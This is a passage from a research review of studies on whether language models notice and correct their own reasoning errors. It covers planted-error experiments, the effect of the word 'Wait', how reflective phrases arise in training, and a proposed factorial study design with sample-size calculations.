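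This raised accuracy on the GSM8K problems from 1.9 to 25.8 per cent. A shift of the same size in a random direction had no effect, and a shift in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to zero. The model therefore treats the same error differently depending on whose text it seems to be in. Even the strongest shift raised accuracy to only 31.4 per cent, less than half the accuracy when the error really was in the user's message. Labels also affect how models evaluate text in other settings. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten models scored text higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as coming from another source.

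Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical reason why generating a token would suppress a model's detection of an error in that token. An error disturbs the model's internal state, and the disturbance can grow or fade as the model continues. They represent each step as a matrix, multiply the matrices together and take the spectral radius ρ, the largest absolute value among the product's eigenvalues. If ρ is at least 1, the disturbance doesn't fade. They argue that the model's later predictions then agree with the error, so the model can't detect it. This doesn't happen with an error in the user's message, because that error enters as fixed text.

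This doesn't fit the experiment it is meant to explain. In both versions of Tsui's test, the experimenter wrote the planted error, so it was fixed text even when it appeared in the model's reply.

The proposal also fails to explain how a word such as "Wait" could restore correction. According to Petrova and Vejsiu, the word must disturb the internal state by more than (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ). They estimate ρ at 1.31 for Llama-3-8B, which gives a threshold of −0.13, so any word would be enough. To explain "Wait", they instead use a ρ of 0.95, which gives a threshold of 0.026, well below the measured disturbance of 0.243. But at 0.95 their theory predicts no blind spot for the word to remove.

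### What "Wait" adds

When Tsui added the single word "Wait" after the planted error and let the model continue, the blind spot shrank by 89.3 per cent on average. Accuracy rose from 49.9 to 95.7 per cent on the trivial questions, from 18.3 to 79.6 per cent on the GSM8K problems and from 20.0 to 50.4 per cent on the harder mathematics. "But" and "However" also helped, though they raised accuracy on GSM8K to only about 60 per cent.

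One interpretation is that "Wait" triggers an ability the model already has. Adding the word doesn't tell the model that there is an error, where it is or how to fix it. On the trivial questions, a model could often succeed by blindly changing its answer, since half of them ask which of two numbers is larger or smaller. But the answer to a GSM8K problem can be any number, so the model has to work out the right one. On this view, the blind spot resembles a production deficiency in children, who can use a strategy but don't start using it on their own.

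Tsui's training experiment supports this interpretation. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0 per cent. More than 98 per cent of the traces weren't about mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematics, so it probably learned when to look back rather than how to calculate. The 76.0 per cent figure slightly overstates the gain, because on two of the three sets the model also got worse at correcting errors in the user's message. Even so, its accuracy on GSM8K when the error was in its own text rose from 1.9 to 36.3 per cent.

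The other interpretation is that "Wait" is a very short prompt. People who interrupt a calculation with "wait" in ordinary writing usually go on to question it, so a model trained to continue text will do the same. Tsui chose the word because reasoning models often wrote it first after a planted error. QwQ-32B did so in 72.5 per cent of the GSM8K cases. Adding "Wait" to an ordinary model's output therefore gives the model the first word of the correction.

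Tsui's activation measurements don't support either interpretation over the other. "Wait" barely moved the model's internal state towards the user's side, so it doesn't work by making the model treat its own text as somebody else's. Tsui suggests that it works through an association the model learned in early training between such words and re-evaluation, and this association could release the ability.

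In either case, the experimenter supplies the decision to look back, which is the part of self-regulation that the model had left out. When a model writes "wait" itself, its internal state has led to the word. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found internal features just before the word that affect whether the model then restarts, recalls a fact or double-checks. A supplied "Wait" skips that stage. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) similarly found that expressions of uncertainty inserted by the researchers steered four open-weight models away from wrong paths, but that the models were poor at monitoring themselves as they wrote.

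So "Wait" counts as a minimal request. A correction that follows it can show that a model is able to repair an error, but not that it would have noticed the error unprompted.

### Adding "Wait" after correct text

The best way to decide between the two interpretations is to also add "Wait" after correct steps. If the model then reports errors mainly where the experimenter planted them, the word has led it to check the solution. If it reports errors about as often in correct solutions, it is mostly writing what usually follows "wait".

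She should count the errors the model reports and check whether each report names the right step, because final answers alone could mislead her. A model that solved every problem from scratch would repair most of the faulty solutions and keep most of the correct ones without detecting any errors. She also needs a neutral word for comparison, such as "Next", because any added word keeps the model from ending its reply.

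Tsui doesn't report this control, and the evidence from elsewhere is incomplete. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) added "Wait" to short or unfinished answers on a reasoning task. In models that further training hadn't damaged, accuracy usually fell by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points, and in one case by 9.3, so the word made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. The word doesn't always lead to a revision, either. *Oops, Wait* (2026) found that reasoning models often write "wait" in correct solutions and then recheck them.

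Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, ran the comparison directly by adding "Wait" or "Next" after correct steps. A version of the OLMo-3 model trained by reinforcement learning revised the correct step about 15 percentage points more often after "Wait", according to a language model that judged the continuations. That would favour the second interpretation, but the judge detected only about 27 per cent of the revisions that human experts identified. An automatic count of changed numbers showed no difference between the words, but it was also unreliable, because a second language model confirmed only 5 of 50 flagged changes. Kou and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

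They also tested whether the model would write "wait" when nobody supplied the word. They gave it the beginning of a solution, either correct or with one planted arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences it wrote.

| Version of OLMo-3 | Wrote "wait" after an error | Wrote "wait" after correct steps | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 |
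| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 |

The model wrote "wait" two to three times as often after a planted error as after a correct step. The two kinds of text differed only in the error, so neither compliance nor a habit of writing "wait" at random can explain the difference. The model did sometimes write "wait" after correct steps, which shows that some habit remains. Kou and colleagues planted only arithmetic errors and did not count repairs, so the test shows that the model detects such errors unasked but not that it goes on to fix them. The base model already had much of this ability, probably because its training data included reasoning traces.

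## Where models that check themselves unasked learned to do it

Reasoning models often reflect without being asked, as OLMo-3 did after planted errors. This seems to answer the objection that self-directed text only follows the prompt, but training may have produced the behavior that a prompt would otherwise elicit. If a model learned to write "wait, let me check" from solutions in its training data, or was rewarded for writing it, the checking may be a trained habit that looks spontaneous.

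### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

The best-known test case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the company DeepSeek built while developing its reasoning model R1. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe training it from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using reinforcement learning. They skipped the usual earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, partly because human solutions often leave out the writer's reflection and checking.

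Every training question came inside a template describing a conversation with an assistant who "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then answers, with tags around each part. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and a program scored them by fixed rules. Responses earned equally weighted rewards for giving a correct answer and for putting the reasoning inside the tags. The score didn't depend on what the reasoning contained.

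The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each response with the others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose all 16 responses have the right format, 4 are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 point. Each correct response then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct responses more likely and the tokens in the wrong ones less likely. "Let me check that" will therefore become more common if it tends to appear in correct responses, whether or not it helped make them correct.

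Throughout its training, R1-Zero's template asked it to reason but never mentioned errors or checking. Compliance can easily explain why R1-Zero reasons before it answers, but it less easily explains why the model goes back over its work. Still, the template describes an assistant thinking "in the mind", and a base model might continue that scene with the kind of muttering that people associate with thought, as GPT-4o did with the child and the blocks.

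### The "aha moment"

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 training steps, and its responses became much longer. Guo and colleagues counted how often the responses used ten reflective words chosen by three experts, such as "mistake", "verify" and "but", and the count rose five- to sevenfold. The word "wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

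They call this change an "aha moment", after a response from a partly trained version of the model. The model was solving an equation with nested square roots and had squared it twice, which gave a fourth-degree polynomial. It then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", went back to the original equation and squared both sides again. The printed example stops before the model reaches an answer, so we can't tell whether the second attempt went better.

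Longer responses may explain both counts. They could account for all of the fivefold to sevenfold rise if it was measured per response. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that R1-Zero's correct responses to a set of mathematics questions were eight times as long as the base model's. The spike in "wait" came at about the time DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length, at step 8,200, which also made the responses longer.

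R1, the model in the experiments on planted errors and early commitment to an answer, is a weaker test case than R1-Zero. Before any reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained R1 on R1-Zero's reasoning, which people and a language model had rewritten in a natural, conversational style. The company preferred first-person examples that included reflection because users find them more engaging. R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero, which usually writes "we" or avoids pronouns. Guo and colleagues warn that R1's vivid style mainly reflects their own engineering.

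Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Aha Moments*, found the same preference for "I" in smaller models trained on R1's output, and suggest that it shows greater self-awareness. That is unlikely, because DeepSeek says it chose the pronoun to please users. Yang and colleagues also cite a replication of R1-Zero's training in which the model learned to correct itself without adopting the human-like tone, so self-correction and the tone can each occur without the other.

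### What the base model already wrote

To find out how much of this came from reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 mathematics questions in R1-Zero's template. The base model already wrote "Aha!" and "wait". On a problem about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking", then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows.

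The stage direction suggests that such phrases come from the base model's training data. DeepSeek trained that model on web pages and e-books, and some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues add that the mathematics and code in this data exposed the model to a large amount of written reasoning. R1-Zero's base model had therefore been trained on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning, which provided none to copy.

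The template also changed how base models behaved before any reinforcement learning. Without it, DeepSeek-V3-Base often continued the question instead of answering it. But two Qwen models did much better when given only the question.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 61.8% | 69.0% |
| Qwen's own template | 33.0% | 50.6% |
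| R1-Zero's template | 21.2% | 0.0% |

Reinforcement learning then raised the smaller model's average over five benchmarks to about 40 per cent with any of the three templates, as long as the training questions were suitable. Part of the gain under a bad template therefore came from recovering an ability that the template had suppressed. Similarly, a base model that seldom checks its work under one prompt may check it often under another, so comparing reflection before and after training requires more than one prompt.

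### Tracing the word "wait"

In the October 2026 study that included the planted-error test on OLMo-3, Kou and colleagues also measured how often 120 models and training checkpoints wrote the word "wait" on MATH-500. They treated a rate below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens as absence. In the table, "zero-RL" means reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, as with R1-Zero, and reasoning traces are long written solutions, usually from another reasoning model.

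| Training | Models that write "wait" | Median per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL, starting without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, starting without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Further training of a base model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

The zero-RL models in the first row improved by a median of 42.9 percentage points without picking up the word "wait". One of them, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, went from 10.8 to 91.4 per cent and wrote the word four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Its starting score was low partly because of the template. The one exception, which did pick up the word, was trained from a Qwen3 base model that had written it once in 434,190 tokens. Kou and colleagues suspect that the base model's training data had made the word available, although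 the model hardly ever used it.

OLMo-3's developers have released versions from every stage of its training, which show when the model began to write "wait" often. After the first stage, on general text, it wrote the word about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. After the next stage, for which the developers had added reasoning traces, the rate was 4.03. Reinforcement learning on the finished base model later raised the rate from about 5 to 12.7.

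Models seem to learn even the vocabulary of their traces. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, the one trace-trained model that didn't fully adopt "wait", opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. The comparisons between rows are observational, since the models also differ in their data and training methods. The zero-RL runs cover only models with up to 32 billion parameters, while R1-Zero has 671 billion. But R1-Zero's base model already wrote "wait", so reinforcement learning most likely just made the word more common.

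### Origin and function

The phrases may be imitation. People and other models write "wait" in their solutions, and a model trained on those solutions writes it too. But a phrase learned by imitation could still help a model regulate itself. In Vygotsky's theory, children get their self-talk from adults, and the impulsive children Meichenbaum and Goodman studied made fewer errors with self-talk they had learned from a script.

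The second reading's logic is sound. The "Aha!" in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the date when "wait" entered OLMo-3 and DeepSeek's rewriting of R1's style are evidence only about where reflective language came from. They refute the idea that reinforcement learning created it from nothing and show that there was plenty to imitate, but they can't show whether a model uses it to regulate its work.

The planted-error test does give evidence about the function of "wait". Even the OLMo-3 base model, which had almost certainly picked up the word from its training data, wrote it more often after errors, so a model can learn a word from its data and still use it when there is something to correct.

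### Checking without the word

Reinforcement learning may still teach a model to check its work, even if it doesn't supply the word. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, trained ten base models on about 8,000 mathematics problems each and rewarded only correct answers. GPT-4o labelled responses that verified a result or backtracked (gave up one approach for another). In Mistral-Small-24B, these behaviours rose from nearly 0 to about 50 per cent. In one response, the trained model substituted its solution into the original expression, found that it didn't work, wrote "let's try another possibility" and reached the right answer.

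Kou and colleagues found that the same trained model used "wait" less than 0.01 times per 1,000 tokens. The zero-RL models hadn't replaced it with other openers, such as "hold on" and "let me check". So Mistral seems to have learned to check its work without learning the usual words for it, which is the best evidence that the habit isn't purely inherited. It is also a reason to be wary of measuring reflection by counting words.

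Zeng and colleagues also tested whether training had only made the base model's good answers more frequent. If so, the base model should catch up when given many attempts at each problem. With up to 128 attempts, Mistral's base model remained at least 13 percentage points behind the trained one on two sets of competition problems. The gap reflects problem-solving ability, and checking may be only part of that ability. The larger Qwen2.5 models, which already checked their work at the start of training, improved while checking about as often as before.

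These behaviour counts rely on GPT-4o's labels, which may be unreliable. Kou and colleagues asked experts and two language models to label 60 sentences from OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning. By the experts' labels, the share of revisions rose from 1.3 to 15.9 per cent. By one language model's labels, it fell from 26.0 to 12.9 per cent, while the other model's labels were close to the experts'. Mistral's rise is too large to dismiss, but human labels would make it more convincing.

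### Habits that help a model learn

The strongest evidence that such habits are useful comes from adding them to a model that lacks them. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

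Gandhi and colleagues gave two base models of similar size the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a number puzzle. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60 per cent accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30 per cent. Before this training, Qwen already checked its results and backtracked much more than Llama. The researchers therefore first trained Llama on Countdown solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that showed these two habits and two others, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target number. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen or better.

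Two controls show that the improvement came from the habits in the example solutions, not from longer text or correct answers. When the reasoning in the examples was removed or replaced with placeholder tokens of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30 to 35 per cent. When the examples had the right habits but only wrong answers, it did as well as with correct ones.

The habits could also come from text other than examples of the game. Gandhi and colleagues trained one version of Llama on mathematical web pages rewritten to contain many of these habits, and another on pages rewritten to contain almost none. After reinforcement learning, only the first version matched Qwen. In this case, we know that the model got the habits from text and that they helped it learn.

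A habit of backtracking can help during training by leading the model to try more solutions, some of which earn a reward. This function is slightly different from self-regulation, because the finished model may backtrack without having noticed a mistake. Gandhi and colleagues didn't plant errors or edit the checks to test this.

Qwen's text also changed late in training. The model stopped writing remarks such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another until it found the answer. This resembles Vygotsky's account of self-talk becoming silent as a child masters a task, though it is hard to know how far the resemblance goes. Qwen still had to recognize the right combination, so writing fewer checking remarks doesn't mean it stopped checking.

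### Does reward keep only the phrases that help?

A phrase that survives reinforcement learning is not necessarily useful, because whether a habit survives depends partly on which others the model has. In the Countdown experiment, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking while the other two habits declined. But each of those two survived when the examples paired it only with backtracking.

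GRPO also gives credit too coarsely for the argument to work, because a useless phrase in a successful response is reinforced along with the rest. Liu and colleagues also found a problem with how the algorithm divides each response's effect by its length. If two wrong responses of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens have the same advantage, each token in the longer one receives a quarter of the penalty. Training therefore favours longer wrong responses, which leave more room for "wait". When Liu and colleagues removed this division and a related adjustment for difficulty, wrong responses became much shorter and accuracy didn't suffer.

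Reward can also eliminate a reflective phrase. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 correct solutions containing sentences that began with "Wait", after which it wrote the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, its accuracy had risen from 41.0 to 77.6 per cent, even though "wait" no longer appeared in a sample of three million tokens. The same thing happened when they allowed longer responses, so the length limit wasn't the reason.

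The opposite happened in OLMo-3 with its developers' training method, though Kou and colleagues' own method slightly reduced the frequency of "wait" in the same base model. The model became better at telling errors from correct steps, but it also needed less evidence of an error before it wrote "wait", with its criterion falling from 0.46 to 0.01. At a lower sampling temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely tokens more often, it wrote "wait" about once every 13 tokens (76.5 times per 1,000), more often than any problem requires. Reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened both a real response to errors and a habit of writing "wait".

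The prompt still had an influence after training. On MMLU-Pro, whose official prompt includes worked examples, the same trained model wrote "wait" 0.22 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 17.1 on GSM8K. The two benchmarks cover different subjects, which could explain some of the gap, but examples in the prompt also suppressed reasoning in Ariel and colleagues' experiments.

### Coding what the reflection contains

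If a model reflects because reflection helps, its responses with reflection should be more accurate than those without it. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses from R1-Zero to each question on which it had reflected at least once in eight attempts. On nearly half the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate. But if R1-Zero reflects mainly when an attempt is going badly, equal accuracy could mean that reflection corrected some of those attempts.

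Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, sorted 277,534 steps of DeepSeek-R1's mathematical reasoning into 17 categories. Four of them describe reflection: checking the work so far, considering what would have happened otherwise, identifying the cause of a failure and adjusting the strategy. In one geometry problem, R1 found that its coordinates gave a triangle an area of 81, although part of that triangle was supposed to have an area of 288. It concluded that the coordinates were only for drawing the figure and wrote "Let me start over." Most of R1's reflection only checked earlier work.

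R1 and QwQ often rechecked their work after reaching an answer, but this rarely helped. R1 corrected five wrong answers, all by changing the format. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. This suggests that final checks in these models are mostly habit. In MiniMax-M2, a newer model, checking was more common in correct solutions and seemed to work better.

Chen and colleagues then took 62 cases in which R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer, removed the reasoning that followed the answer, and asked for richer reflection, with instructions and examples. The models corrected 43 of them. They could often repair a wrong answer, then, but because every case began with an error, the test doesn't show that they could tell wrong answers from right ones.

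Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled most of the steps. Its agreement with experts was good overall (a kappa of 0.81) but only 0.59 when every category counted equally. Agreement was lower for rare categories, such as identifying the cause of a failure, which matter most here. The experts also started from labels the program had already filled in, which may have inflated the agreement.

These labels are more informative than the block-play categories because they separate a bare "let me check" from a diagnosis and can be compared with whether the answer changed. But even perfect labels would describe only the text, so they couldn't show whether R1 started over because of its remark about the coordinates. Finding that out would require editing the remark and seeing whether R1 still started over.

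## Combining the tests in one study

Each test so far leaves at least one explanation open. Removing the request can rule out compliance but not habit. Planting an error doesn't distinguish a model that notices mistakes from one that revises everything, unless the experimenter also gives the model a correct version. A probe can show that a model registered an error but not that it acted on it. The published results also come from different models, problems and scoring rules, so they are hard to combine. Running the tests together on the same model and problems would be better.

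The underlying question is construct validity, which Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, defines as the accumulated evidence for interpreting a score as a sign of a theoretical property. Lin reviews studies that give psychological tests to language models and argues that many of the researchers rely on face validity, concluding that they have measured moral reasoning or anxiety because the output looks like it. In one case, GPT models seemed to have human-like moral preferences, such as saving more lives. Many of these preferences reversed when other researchers changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

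Lin also describes a dilemma very close to the prompt paradox. With a vague prompt, the model may do something other than what the researcher intended, but if the prompt specifies the task too fully, the study may measure only how well the model follows instructions. No single prompt avoids both problems, so the experimenter has to vary the request for checking independently of the need for it.

### Setting up the conditions

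A factorial design tests combinations of two or more factors, the things the experimenter varies. Here the factors are the request to check (four kinds), the planted error (present or absent) and problem difficulty (easy or hard). This gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, or cells.

Every prompt contains the problem, the same instruction to solve it and show the working, and one further sentence:

| Request | Example of the further sentence |
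|---|---|
| Absent | "The problem comes from a set that many students have tried before." |
| Neutral | "As you work, check each step and decide whether it is right." |
| Error-presupposing | "Your working will contain a mistake, so find it and correct it." |
| Forbidding | "Once you have written a step, do not recheck or change it." |

All four sentences have twelve words, and the first is only filler. The experimenter should write roughly eight versions of each, because small changes in wording can have a large effect. When Ariel and colleagues reworded the one sentence that asked for a final answer, which of two models gained more from chain-of-thought changed in 13 per cent of pairs on GSM8K. They ran every condition under 24 randomly drawn prompt templates, some of them repeats.

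The procedure is then:

1. Collect 800 easy and 800 hard problems, each with one answer that a program can check. Rate their difficulty by how often other models get them wrong in forced answers, or by how long people take, but not by the tested model's own results.
2. Have the tested model solve each problem without a request to check, and keep a correct solution. Replace any problem that it never solves in 20 attempts.
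3. Cut the solution about halfway through, so that there is still work to do. The last remaining step is the target step.
4. Make a second copy with an error in the target step. Where possible, use a wrong step that the model wrote in one of its failed attempts.
5. Put each copy at the start of the model's reply under each of the four requests, and let the model continue. This gives eight replies per problem and 12,800 in total.
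6. Separately, put the faulty working in the user's message, as Tsui did, to find out which errors the model can recognize at all.

The experimenter should run the cells in random order on one fixed version of the model. If she ran one request in March and another in April, an unannounced update could look like an effect of the prompt.

### What to record

The main outcome is whether the model revises the target step, that is, rejects it or replaces it with a different one. If the model writes "let me check" and then confirms the step, that doesn't count as a revision. The target step is in the same place in both copies, so the revision rates for sound and faulty working are directly comparable.

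The study has to score the final answer separately, because a model can reject a faulty step and still get the wrong answer, or ignore the step and get the right one.

If the model's weights are open, the experimenter can train a probe to distinguish faulty steps from sound ones. The probe reads the activations at the end of the target step, before the model has written anything about that step. She should train it on other problems and also test it on the model's natural mistakes, in case it has learned only what planted errors look like. If the probe detects an error that the model then builds on, information about the error was available but the model didn't use it. A failure to detect the error is harder to interpret, because the information may be present in a form the probe can't read.

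None of this shows that the written revision guides what the model writes next. To test that, the experimenter takes a few hundred replies in which the model objected to the target step, changes the objection to an endorsement, and checks whether the model still recalculates.

### An invented example

The most informative part of the design is the two-by-two comparison, which crosses the type of request (none or neutral) with the quality of the working (sound or faulty). The invented revision rates below illustrate what compliance, self-regulation and a cued ability might look like. A model with a cued ability can find errors but looks for them only when prompted, like the children who could rehearse but didn't.

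| Explanation | No request: no error / error | Neutral request: no error / error | Effect of request | Effect of error | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 2% / 4% | 40% / 42% | 38 points | 2 points | 0 points |
| Self-regulation | 3% / 45% | 6% / 60% | 9 points | 48 points | 12 points |
| Cued ability | 3% / 5% | 8% / 60% | 30 points | 27 points | 50 points |

The effect of the request is the average rate with the request minus the average rate without it. For the cued ability, this is (8 + 60) / 2 − (3 + 5) / 2, or 30 points. The effect of the error is the average rate for faulty working minus the average for sound working, which is (5 + 60) / 2 − (3 + 8) / 2, or 27 points. The interaction is how much the request changes the effect of the error, which is (60 − 8) − (5 − 3), or 50 points.

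The complying model revises far more when asked, but it revises sound steps almost as often as faulty ones. The self-regulating model revises mostly faulty steps, even when not asked. A model with the cued ability looks for errors only when asked, and then revises a step only if it finds an error. A model that revises out of trained habit might revise about 40 per cent of target steps in all four cells, in which case all the effects would be close to zero.

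The example also shows why a study needs all the cells to answer the question. Without a request, the complying model (2 and 4 per cent) looks like the one with the cued ability (3 and 5 per cent). The cued ability looks like self-regulation if the study only tests models with a request (8 and 60 per cent against 6 and 60 per cent). If every solution contained an error, compliance and the cued ability would look similar, because both models would revise rarely without a request and often with one.

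An interaction in percentage points can mislead because it may reflect only a greater willingness to revise. Signal detection theory separates this willingness (the criterion) from the ability to tell faulty steps from sound ones (d′). For the self-regulating model, d′ is 1.76 without the request and 1.81 with it, so the 12-point interaction is almost entirely a change of criterion. For the model with the cued ability, d′ rises from 0.24 to 1.66, so the request makes it much better at telling faulty steps from sound ones.

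The other cells help with cases that the two-by-two leaves unclear. If a model still revises mainly faulty steps when the prompt forbids revision, it can't be doing so out of compliance, but if it stops, it may just be following the instruction. The request that presupposes an error shows how far wording can push the model into revising correct steps. Varying difficulty helps to identify habit, because a model that revises more on hard problems, whether or not the step is wrong, may be responding to how the problem looks.

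### How many problems the study needs

The usual standard is an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none. For a given difference δ, the number of problems needed in each cell is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Σ p(1 − p) / δ²

Here p is the revision rate in a cell, and the sum covers all cells in the comparison. The formula extends the standard one for two groups given in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5 per cent and 80 per cent standards.

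For a 10-point difference between two cells with rates near 50 per cent, the sum is about 0.5 and δ is 0.10, so the study needs 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 392, or about 400, problems per cell. An interaction of the same size involves four cells, so the sum is about 1.0 and the study needs about 800 problems per cell. The total rises from 800 replies to 3,200. *In Search of the Lost Interaction* (Schweizer and Köppel, 2025) gives the same fourfold ratio for an effect that is present in one condition and absent in the other.

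The invented interactions would need fewer problems because their rates are further from 50 per cent and the effects are larger. The 12-point interaction for self-regulation would need about 310 problems per cell. The 50-point interaction for the cued ability would need only about a dozen, though the formula is unreliable for such small numbers. But the 2-point difference between 40 and 42 per cent in the compliance example would need about 9,500 per cell. A study of ordinary size can therefore set a limit on how much a model responds to errors, but it can't show that the model ignores them completely, so the experimenter should decide beforehand what size of difference would matter.

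With 800 problems per cell, the study can test the interaction separately for easy and hard problems. It is less sensitive to a difference in the interaction between them, because that comparison involves eight cells and the smallest difference it could reliably detect is about 14 points. Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, note that many medical trials meant to test an interaction were too small to do so. They recommend naming the main comparisons in advance. Interactions have also replicated poorly in psychology and economics. In one set of replication attempts that Schweizer and Köppel describe, 8 of 41 interactions replicated, compared with 48 of 90 other effects.

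Using the same problems in every cell reduces the number of problems needed, because some problems prompt more revision than others regardless of condition. The experimenter can calculate the interaction for each problem as a difference of differences and then average the results, as *A tutorial on using the paired t test for power calculations* explains. If outcomes for the same problem correlate at 0.3 between any two cells, the number needed falls by 30 per cent, from 800 to 560.

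Adding replies per problem improves precision less than adding problems does. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives formulas for calculating the difference. If the chance of a revision varied evenly from 0 to 100 per cent across problems, 100 problems with eight replies each would estimate a cell's rate about as precisely as 240 problems with one reply each. Treating the 800 replies as independent would make the reported margin of error too small. Miller also advises against lowering the sampling temperature just to reduce random variation, because this can change the behaviour under study.

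Extra runs cost little, so an experimenter can easily find an apparent effect by trying dozens of prompts and reporting the one that worked. She should therefore register the wordings, scoring rules and main comparisons before the full run. If she compares many models, she also has to correct for the number of comparisons. Chandrahas (2026) provides free software for this in *evalci*. When he applied it to a published ranking of nine models, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were too small to distinguish from chance.

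### How the study can go wrong

The easiest problem to overlook is that a request to check makes the prompt longer, and the extra text may affect the model regardless of its content. The filler sentence controls for this, and running some problems without any added sentence shows whether that control is needed. If the filler changes the revision rate, the length or position of the added text has its own effect. The added sentences also need to have the same number of tokens, which may differ from the number of words.

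Token limits can hide an effect completely. Suppose that, when given both a request and an error, the self-regulating model in the example writes so much that a fifth of its replies reach the limit before the revision. Its observed rate falls from 60 to 48 per cent, and the 12-point interaction disappears, because 48 − 6 equals 45 − 3. A higher share of unfinished replies in some cells than in others is a warning sign of this problem. Ariel and colleagues put unfinished outputs in a separate category, which is better than counting them as failures to revise. Researchers can also use a pilot run to find out how high the limit has to be for nearly every reply to finish.

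Many commercial models hide their reasoning or show only a summary. A model may then use its hidden reasoning to find a planted error and give the right answer with no visible revision. The study would record high accuracy after planted errors but a low revision rate, perhaps with a rise in billed reasoning tokens. A summary doesn't solve this, since it may leave out a false start that the model corrected.

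Limited access to closed models is also a problem. Tsui found that most of them don't let an outsider write the beginning of a reply, and Ariel and colleagues report that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off. The experimenter could put the faulty working in an earlier turn of the conversation, but she would then need another user message to get a response, which could itself prompt the model to check its work. The full protocol therefore works best on open-weight models.

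The judge should decide whether the target step changed, without seeing the request or knowing which copy contained the error. Counting the word "wait" as a correction would measure vocabulary rather than behaviour. Tsui found that the most common first word after a planted error in GSM8K problems was "Wait" for QwQ-32B, "But" for DeepSeek-R1 and "The" for Gemma 3 12B. Counting "wait" would therefore make QwQ-32B look the most self-correcting of the three, regardless of what it wrote next.

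Even a good judge makes mistakes, which shrink the measured effects. If it detects 80 per cent of real revisions and wrongly reports a revision in 10 per cent of the other replies, every true difference is multiplied by 0.70 (0.80 − 0.10). In the self-regulation example, the error's 42-point effect without a request would be measured as about 29 points. Mistakes are a worse problem when they are more common in some cells than in others. Models that have been asked to check will write "let me check" more often, and a judge that mistakes this for a revision will report an effect of the request where there is none. People should therefore label a sample of replies from every cell.

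Planted errors may also differ from the model's own. Taking wrong steps from its failed attempts helps, but the experimenter is still inserting them into solutions that were going well. She should add a set of natural failures, cut off just after the first wrong step, and compare the revision rates. If the model revises planted errors often but natural ones rarely, we can learn little about ordinary use from the main result. Tsui also sorts errors into misreadings of the problem, bad plans and slips in carrying out the plan. Reporting the results for each kind would show whether one accounts for most of the revisions.

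If the model saw the test problems in training, it may remember the answers and reach them despite the error. A sign of this is that the model often answers published problems correctly without any revision, but does so less often on versions with new numbers. A model that gives the old answer to a changed problem has almost certainly memorized it. Published collections of planted errors have the same weakness, because later models may have trained on the errors and their corrections.

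Another problem is that even a neutral request to check may lead the model to think an error is likely. Lin describes a similar case, in which researchers told a model that a product cost $8 instead of $5 to see how the price affected demand. The model seems to have assumed that competitors' prices had changed too. The experimenter can test whether the request has this effect by telling the model in some runs that half of all solutions contain a mistake, and in others that one in ten does. If the request makes much less difference once the model has this information, part of its effect came from what it implied about errors. The added information may also change how the model checks, so these runs should be separate from the main comparison.

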